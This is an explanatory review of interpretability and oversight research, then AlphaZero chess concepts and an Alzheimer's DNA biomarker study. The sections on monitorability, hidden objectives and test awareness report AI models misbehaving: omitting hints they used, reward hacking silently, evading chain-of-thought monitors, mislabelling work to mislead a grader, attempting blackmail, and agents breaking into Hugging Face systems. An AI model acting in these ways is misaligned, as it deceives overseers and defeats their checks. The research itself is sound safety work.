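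Because the attention patterns are copied from the original model, the graph also shows what information moved between words but not why. In one multiple-choice test, Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which was active on 1945, but it did not show how Haiku had recognised that 1945 was correct. The researchers found features that respond to the correct option only after investigating further. The graph for the cosine problem also doesn't show why Haiku used the suggested answer at all.

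Graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can help explain an answer. Features that lead Haiku to say it cannot answer are active by default, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that switch them off. When the researchers activated features for a known answer while Haiku processed the invented name Michael Batkin, it responded that Batkin played chess. A graph of the Michael Jordan prompt alone would not include the switched-off features, so the researchers found them by comparing prompts with known and unknown names.

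Even where a graph gives a clear account, the replacement model may use a different mechanism from the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared each feature's influence on later features in the graphs with the effect of removing that feature. They found a correlation of 0.72, so the graphs are a useful guide. When they made the same change in both models, the results agreed reasonably well one layer later but increasingly diverged after that.

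These gaps limit what a negative result can show about safety. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

Anthropic released software that lets anyone produce attribution graphs for popular open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The developers used it to study multi-step reasoning in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic addressed some of the method's gaps by extending the graphs to attention. They split how strongly one word attends to another into contributions from pairs of features, one at each word. This can show why information moved between words, but there are far more pairs to examine than single features.

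Arora and colleagues trace circuits through a model's own neurons instead of the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much worse than transcoder features on all their measures, including interpretability. It is therefore unsettled whether transcoders are worth the large amount of compute needed to train them.

### Hints that models use but do not mention

The cosine problem is a single, rather artificial case, but behavioural tests can measure how often a model leaves out something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to write long reasoning before answering, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option or an answer hidden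 in data attached to the question.

They then looked at the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added. The hint had probably determined the answer in these cases, and the researchers corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

They also trained models in six artificial environments where choosing a marked wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

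These tests cover many questions and produce a rate, which circuit tracing cannot yet do, but they detect only influences that the experimenter has planted. A circuit-tracing graph could in principle reveal an influence that nobody suspected. The cosine example doesn't show that it would, because Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess about the problem before they traced it.

### Reasoning that models can control

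Developers also use written reasoning to watch for dangerous behaviour. This requires only enough information to recognise a problem, not a complete account of the computation. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as how well someone can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI has credited monitoring with helping its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. It also reports that Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, joined others in 2025 in describing written reasoning as a "fragile" safeguard.

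In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's safety documentation, which describes "a substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. One test measured whether a model could follow instructions about how to write its reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these results for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

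| Model | Followed instructions to change its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A high score is undesirable here, because a model that can control its reasoning text could keep incriminating steps out of it. In some tests, Astra wrote much less reasoning after OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring the text. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only commands to software tools.

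These findings do not show that Astra evades monitoring in ordinary use. OpenAI notes that they come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered roughly half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if those warnings depended on reading the model's reasoning, the lower number could reflect weaker monitoring as well as better behaviour.

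Pachocki and colleagues expect more capable models to be harder to monitor. They base this on two imperfect proxies for monitorability, which are how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control the reasoning they write. Models that predicted text better before further training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some design changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers, can increase control over their written reasoning, as can training on text written by other models.

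A looped transformer sends information through the same layers several times before producing a token, which lets it do more computation without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's use of this design in Astra alarmed several safety experts, mainly because other companies might adopt it and take it further. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026) reports that Pachocki called the original report about Astra's design "confused" but gave no details.

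The decline has continued in at least some tests, in which OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

### When stated reasons are informative

These results suggest that a plausible reason in fluent text is not enough evidence of what produced an answer, although a model's stated reasons can be accurate. Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, but its written steps for the square root of 0.64 matched the computation that the researchers could trace. The models in the hint experiment also sometimes acknowledged the hint.

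A model's statement about itself can also depend on something inside the model without being quite accurate. Haiku's statement that it does not know which sport Michael Batkin plays depends partly on whether the name is familiar. This usually works, because a model tends to have more information about people whose names are familiar. But Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Haiku recognised a researcher's name and, apparently for that reason, invented a paper by that person.

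Haiku described carrying the 1 after it had already produced 95, so that description could not have contributed to the answer. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can contribute, because the model reads it while producing later tokens. A transformer has a limited number of layers in which to compute each token, but it can write down an intermediate result and use it in further steps. If a task needs more steps than the layers can perform, the model has to use the text, so a reader can learn something from it about how the model reached its answer.

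Models could easily use the hints in the Anthropic experiment without writing anything down. So in 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran similar experiments in which the undesirable behaviour was difficult enough to require written reasoning. That reasoning showed what the models were doing, and they could hide it only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. This fits OpenAI's view that Astra's ability to evade monitoring may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also explains why Pachocki and colleagues measure what models can do without writing, since tasks that once required written steps may stop requiring them.

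Written reasoning has already helped investigate a break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Infobae reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation, said his work would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Financial Express reports that in simulated attacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra's reasoning often identified the limits of its task before Astra went beyond them. This was informative, though it did not explain why Astra continued.

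An explicit plan to exceed the limits gives a monitor reason to stop the model, even if the text omits other causes of the behaviour. The absence of such a plan is weaker evidence that the model is safe, particularly if the model can do the task without writing its steps, has evidence that it is being monitored, or has been trained in a way that makes it less likely to write things that monitors penalise. Even when the text contains every step of a necessary calculation, it may omit what led the model to do that calculation. In the cosine problem, multiplying 0.8 by 5 was a real step towards the answer, but the text did not show where the 0.8 came from.

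## Inspecting the internals of frontier models before release

Before releasing a model, developers want to know whether it has aims or suspicions that its answers do not reveal. Its written reasoning can also omit these, so some developers examine its activations as well. It is hard to tell whether this works, because nobody knows what undisclosed aims or suspicions, if any, an ordinary model has. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic therefore published an exercise in which the answer was known.

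### A planted objective

Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. A reward model is a network that rates a language model's answers during training, in place of a human judge. They trained the model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these biases and conceal why. The model also exploited biases that appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim.

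Four teams that did not know the objective investigated the model. Three could examine its weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. With so few teams, this is weak evidence that access to the weights and training data helped. If that access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without it.

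The exercise also doesn't separate the value of internals from that of training data, because the successful teams had both. They used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The data gave them an advantage that auditors may not have in practice, since it included documents describing the biases that the model exploited.

### Test awareness in system cards

Developers often release a model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes using the model's internals to address a problem with behavioural tests. Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, so it might have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

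According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. They were also active when the model processed emails designed to elicit blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests had probably improved the model's scores somewhat, but a large part of its improvement over earlier models had other causes.

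This conclusion depends on having suppressed the right features. If the model also represented its suspicion in another way, it could have stopped mentioning the test but still behaved well because it suspected one. Participants in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment* disagreed about the behavioural evidence. One argued that test awareness could not be the main explanation for the good behaviour, because some tests were identical to situations the model could meet in real use. Another replied that a scheming model would misbehave only very rarely, when it was very confident, so good behaviour in those tests was not strong evidence.

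Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from its scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's output often stated that it was being tested. Anthropic expected that the model also detected the tests when its output did not mention them, and did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real emergencies.

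Later system cards also examined internals for other reasons. In one test of Claude Opus 4.5, an automated auditor gave the model fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had released unsafe models. Opus 4.5 ignored the results and reported invented good news. Anthropic discussed such cases under the heading of deception by omission and monitored the model's features to investigate them. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), lists features labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

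The card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic adds that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on behaviour, but Anthropic considers the trend worth watching closely.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Suppressing a feature requires finding it first. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation would affect what the model writes later. For each layer $\ell$ they computed

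$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

a table of numbers that gives the effect of each number in the activation at position $t$ on each number in the final layer, at the same position or a later one. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over positions and a thousand texts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the model's output weights gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

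Averaging over many texts separates a concept from its use in any one of them. The concept "spider" may raise the score of "eight" in a question about legs and the score of "web" in a story, but its most consistent effect across texts is to make the model more likely to output "spider". An older method, the logit lens, applies the output weights directly to activations from the middle of the model. It works poorly in earlier layers because they represent information differently from the last layer.

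Each token now has a direction in every layer, so researchers can swap one concept for another. Suppose an activation is (2.6, 0.8, 5), and the directions for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation contains 2 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", plus a third component of 5 that belongs to neither. Swapping the two amounts gives (2.2, 1.6, 5).

When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

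The "spider" direction might have contained some of the answer "8", in which case swapping it would not have changed a step in the reasoning. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer.

The lens picks out directions by their effect on words, so their role in unspoken steps is more informative than their influence on what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether other directions would have worked equally well. They averaged activations to get a representation of each concept without the lens, then split it into the part that a small number of lens directions could express, which they call the concept's component in the J-space, and the remainder. They then swapped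 one concept for another using only one part at a time.

| What was exchanged | Model names the new item when asked what it is thinking of (among its top five words) | Model gives the new answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else | 5% | 28% |
| Everything else, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

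The J-space part produced most of the effect, although it accounted for only 6 to 7% of the representation's variation in the first experiment and roughly 10 to 15% in the second. The last row shows that most of the remaining effect also depended on the J-space, because later layers could write the concept back into it.

### What "workspace" means and what lies outside it

The name comes from global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim that a model's J-space functions similarly, because the model can report what is in it, change it on instruction, reason with it and use it for many different tasks. For example, replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The researchers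 take no position on whether the model experiences anything, and they note that a transformer lacks the feedback loops the theory describes in the brain.

The evidence that one concept can serve many tasks is mixed. In a larger set of such exchanges, the intended answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Countries worked best and numbers worst. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions the lens does not find.

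The J-space carries interpretable content from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end, but its capacity is limited. At a typical position in those layers, about 25 lens directions are active, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in those layers at a time.

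One experiment that did not use the lens supports the starting point of this range. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a numerical mixture of two countries. In the early layers, activations changed gradually with the proportions. From about 38% of the model's depth, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

Much of the model's processing happens outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The lens showed "Spanish" during all these tasks, so, as with probes,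 finding a concept in the model did not mean that the model was using it for the task.

The contrast was sharper when Sonnet 4.5 counted characters. When it had to state the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. No numbers appeared when it only had to break lines at the right width, and the same swap had no effect.

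The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still judge sentiment and find answers in a passage, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero when the removal covered the widest range of layers. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write down its steps, which fits the earlier evidence that written text can replace some internal computation.

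If a model reasons with things it might say, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction by interrupting Haiku 4.5 mid-task and training it to answer questions about ethical principles. They never asked these questions in the later tests. On 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means explicitly presenting the bug as real. Removing 176 lens directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score. On a second set of tests, training reduced a deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing such directions raised it only to 0.23.

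### The lens as an audit tool

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-scoring tokens at some layers, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens did not find them either. This is stronger evidence for the value of inspecting internals than the original exercise, because it required neither training data nor suspicious behaviour. But the researchers chose the two words because they knew the objective. An auditor who did not know it would have seen them among words like "chat" and "assistant".

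In another model, which Anthropic had trained to cheat on programming tasks, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" on ordinary coding requests. These words already appeared after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. Their presence therefore shows that the model associates a situation with deception, but not that it intends to deceive.

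The most useful result for judging release tests came from Sonnet 4.5's blackmail scenarios. Gurnee and colleagues removed lens directions for words such as "fictional" and "simulation":

| | Unaltered model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

If the 180 runs were independent, finding no blackmail would make a rate above about 1.7% unlikely. But that limit applies to a model that recognises the test, and more runs would not have shown how it behaves when it doesn't. In most of the altered runs the model still refused on ethical grounds, so test awareness was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. The altered model was compared with an unaltered one, so it is possible that removing the directions also impaired its judgement in other ways.

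### Describing activations in sentences

The lens gives a list of single tokens. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not how the model relates them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a language model to describe an activation in several sentences. A second language model reads only this description and tries to reconstruct the activation. If $z$ is the description of $h$ and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

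$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2.$$

Both models start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, because otherwise the descriptions were nonsense. After full training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

A description can be false even when it produces a good reconstruction. An activation depends on the text the model has just read, so a describer can do well by guessing that text. It may then add plausible details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the describer named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source that the text did not mention. A claim such as "the model suspects a test" could arise in the same way, because the describer may recognise a typical test scenario and infer what a model would think of it.

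The researchers checked for such errors by comparing claims about the text with the text itself. General themes were correct more often than specific details, and claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this measure was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims was substantial and did not fall during training.

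The describer and the reconstructor are unlikely to have developed a private code that merely looked like English, because rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

None of these checks directly tests a claim about what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions and observed the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the instructions to Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random change. In a similar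 experiment, replacing a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse" worked only about half the time.

To check how well the method measures test awareness, the researchers varied how much a situation resembled a test. The descriptions mentioned testing less often when test prompts were more realistic, and rarely mentioned it for real conversations. The descriptions flagged only 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. These results support using the method to measure test awareness across many transcripts, but an individual description could still be a guess.

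Descriptions have also led to practical findings before release. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user's supposed native language, so researchers looked for training examples in which the question had been translated but the answer had not, and found some. During the audit of Mythos Preview, the model used a macro despite an instruction not to, and labelled its work "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions suggested that it regarded the label as a way to mislead a grader, though it did not mention this in anything it wrote.

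Automated auditors with these descriptions were also better than those with other tools at finding why the model from the 2025 exercise misbehaved. They could succeed without the model's training data, which earlier automated auditors had relied on. Internals can therefore provide useful evidence independently of the training data, at least about an objective that researchers planted.

### Asking the model about its own activations

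Researchers can also ask a model about its internal state and compare the answer with a known change to its activations. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this by adding the representation of a concept to a model's activations and asking whether it detected an injected thought. He counted a trial as a success only if the answer reported an injected thought and named the concept. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and injection strength, and they rarely reported an injected thought when there was none.

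In some successful trials, the model reported the thought before writing anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text. Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how such reports can go wrong. He put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident. When he also added the word's representation to the model's earlier activations, the model was more likely to claim it had intended the word.

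Gurnee and colleagues repeated the injection test in 2026 with lens directions, and Sonnet 4.5 named the concept in most trials. This result is not directly comparable with the 20% because they had started the model's answer for it with a claim to have detected a thought, so it only had to name the thought. With nothing injected, its most likely answer was "elephant", so a confident report of a thought is not evidence that there was one. Disabling 1% of the attention heads in the relevant layers, chosen because they carry J-space content between positions, reduced the success rate from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it.

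The J-space also affects how models talk about experience. When the researchers removed its most active content, Sonnet 4.5 described its own thinking in more detached and mechanical language. Its language changed in the same way when it described a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The model's descriptions of its own thinking may therefore draw on a general ability to write about experience, and they are weak evidence about its own state.

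### When an internal check finds nothing

Inspecting internals helps behavioural testing most when it suggests an explanation for a model's behaviour that researchers can then confirm. The Russian answers led researchers to faulty training data, and removing a model's awareness of being tested revealed blackmail that ordinary runs had missed. Finding nothing wrong is much less informative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and a check finds half of them with no false alarms. Of the 950 models that pass, 50 still have a hidden objective, so the risk has fallen only from 10% to about 5%.

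Nobody knows the detection rate for objectives that arise by accident. Researchers mostly estimate it using models in which they planted a problem, so they know roughly what to look for. Even then, much depends on which prompts they examine. In the model trained to cheat on programming tasks, the lens showed no sign of deception on prompts that did not involve code.

A misaligned habit could also bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does, or involve a concept that has no single-token name. In one trial, Gurnee and colleagues computed a score for test awareness from the words "fictional" and "simulation". The score was higher on 12 of 16 evaluations than in real coding sessions. On the other four, Opus 4.6 may not have recognised the test, or it may have recognised it without raising the score. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the main risks of using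 such methods for safety.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which studied its own models and does not release their weights. So outsiders cannot check whether Sonnet 4.5 would attempt blackmail with its test awareness removed, though they can test the methods on open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example with the lens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and describers for several open models.

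Anthropic invited outside comment on the workspace paper, including from two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the paper changed partly in response to questions they asked while preparing their commentary. They could influence which experiments Anthropic reported, but this kind of review is different from having the model and running the experiments independently.

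## Teaching experts what a network has learned: chess and Alzheimer's disease

While Anthropic inspects its models to learn about the models themselves, other researchers inspect networks to learn about the subjects those networks were trained on. They hope that a network that outperforms people has learned something people have missed. They have tried this with a chess program and a model that analyzes DNA in blood samples.

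### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations before choosing a move.

Although AlphaZero never saw a human game, its network represents many of the ideas that people use. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) took concepts such as king safety and piece mobility from a conventional chess engine and added 116 of their own. They then trained linear probes to predict these concepts from the network's activations. For many concepts, the probes did poorly until AlphaZero had trained for about 32,000 steps, then improved quickly. The researchers also predicted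 the network's evaluation of a position from the difference between the players' counts of each kind of piece. After 128,000 steps, the best-fitting weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probes show only correlation. Their probes could detect one concept, the imbalance between the two sides' pieces, in the early layers, but this concept had almost no weight in predicting the network's evaluation.

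For most concepts, the probes' accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the network's 20 main layers. The later layers were therefore computing either the choice of move or something that was not on the researchers' list. When the researchers split the later activations into recurring patterns without using labels, they could not explain most of the patterns. These layers were a natural place to look for chess ideas that people do not have.

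### From preferred moves to a concept

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero had probably learned any concept behind the difference late in training. In each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected.

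They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them can be arbitrary. McGrath and colleagues had trained AlphaZero four times and compared the resulting networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two networks strongly favored one reply and two strongly favored another, although many experts consider the replies equally good.

If $z_t^+$ is the activation after move $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ the activation at the same point in a rejected line, Schut and colleagues looked for a direction $v$ that satisfies

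$$v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \quad \text{for every move } t,$$

and among such directions chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size. This tends to leave most entries at zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

Suppose each activation has three numbers. The preferred line's activation minus the rejected line's is (1, 2, 0) after the first move and (−0.5, 1, 0.5) after the second. Without a margin, $v$ could be all zeros, so let the two sides of the inequality differ by at least 1 each time. The smallest solution is then $v$ = (0, 1, 0), because the second number alone separates the lines at both moves.

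Each AlphaZero layer that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 activations, while a line of play is only a few moves long and supplies few constraints, so some direction will separate almost any two lines. Finding one is therefore weak evidence of a concept. The researchers say that many of their directions applied to only one position or described ideas that people already knew, and they used two filters to remove these.

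The researchers first filtered the concepts by whether they could be taught. For each concept's direction, they collected other positions in which the direction separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept if this training improved its test results more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.

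Students trained on positions chosen for a concept also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from the chosen positions being good training material in general, rather than from the specific concept.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns in each set of activations. They kept a direction only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from grandmasters' games, regardless of how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original number. But grandmasters may know an idea that is rare in their games, because they may seldom get a chance to use it.

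### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last stages. They never named or described a concept to the players. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

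| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, so several moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would lose. On puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster improved from none of four correct to two of four.

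The test resembles the measure of understanding that Barez and colleagues propose, since the players had to predict AlphaZero's moves in new positions. They improved by 22 percentage points, but there was no control group to check whether the second set of puzzles happened to be easier. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the first two stages may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, though they think this is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves.

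The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's continuations in random positions, although the researchers had used this kind of check on the student networks. The result therefore suggests that studying AlphaZero's play helped the grandmasters predict it, but not that the selected concepts were the reason.

The study is also small. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Applying the usual formula to the results for the 13 concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence of a gain is weaker than the reported figure suggests. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

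### Fragment length as a sign of Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. These fragments carry chemical tags called methyl groups, whose pattern differs between cell types and can change with disease. Prima Mente, a company that develops AI for diagnosing brain diseases, trained a model called Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token represents a DNA letter or a methyl group. The largest version of Pleiades has 7 billion weights.

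To detect Alzheimer's disease, Prima Mente added a classifier that combines Pleiades's activations for many fragments into one prediction per person. It trained the classifier on blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of them diagnosed with Alzheimer's. Prima Mente and Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata works, investigated what the classifier relied on. They described this work in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026.

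Probes could accurately read both methylation and fragment length from the last layer of Pleiades, but this did not show which one the classifier used. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradient attribution, which estimates each feature's contribution to the output from how sensitive the output is to that feature. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but according to Goodfire nobody had studied it systematically for Alzheimer's.

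The researchers also found that the activations follow a U-shaped curve as fragments get longer. They suggest that Pleiades represents some lengths more precisely than others, including 167 base pairs, the typical length of DNA wound around one of the protein spools that package it in a cell. But they describe the curvature at this length as a minimum in one place and a peak in another, so their suggestion is hard to assess.

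To test fragment length directly, the researchers built a much simpler classifier that doesn't use Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measures. With only 81 people, many of these would separate patients from controls by chance, so the researchers repeated the selection on 100 random resamplings of the data and kept the 11 measures chosen at least 90% of the time. This removes unstable measures, but a chance pattern in the original 81 people can remain, so the test on new people matters more.

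That test used 25 people from another study. As before, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the simple classifier used | AUC on the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The length classifier performed strongly on its training data, but Goodfire calls its generalisation "moderate". The classifier's interval runs from little better than guessing to nearly perfect and overlaps widely with the interval for methylation, so these results are only weak evidence that length is the better signal.

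The simple classifier is also much easier to understand than Pleiades, because its inputs are 11 quantities that a biologist can measure. But anyone could have built it without looking inside a network, by trying length alongside methylation and cell types. Goodfire claims only that studying the internals helped the researchers decide which of many possible signals to test first. This can save work even when there are other ways to find the signal.

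### The companies' interest and outside checks

The published evidence for the fragment-length finding comes from Goodfire and Prima Mente, which both benefit if the finding holds up. Goodfire describes Prima Mente as a customer that needed to narrow down possible signals to move towards approval by the FDA, the US medicines regulator. The research report calls the work an early proof of concept, while Goodfire advertises it on its *Life Sciences* page as "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

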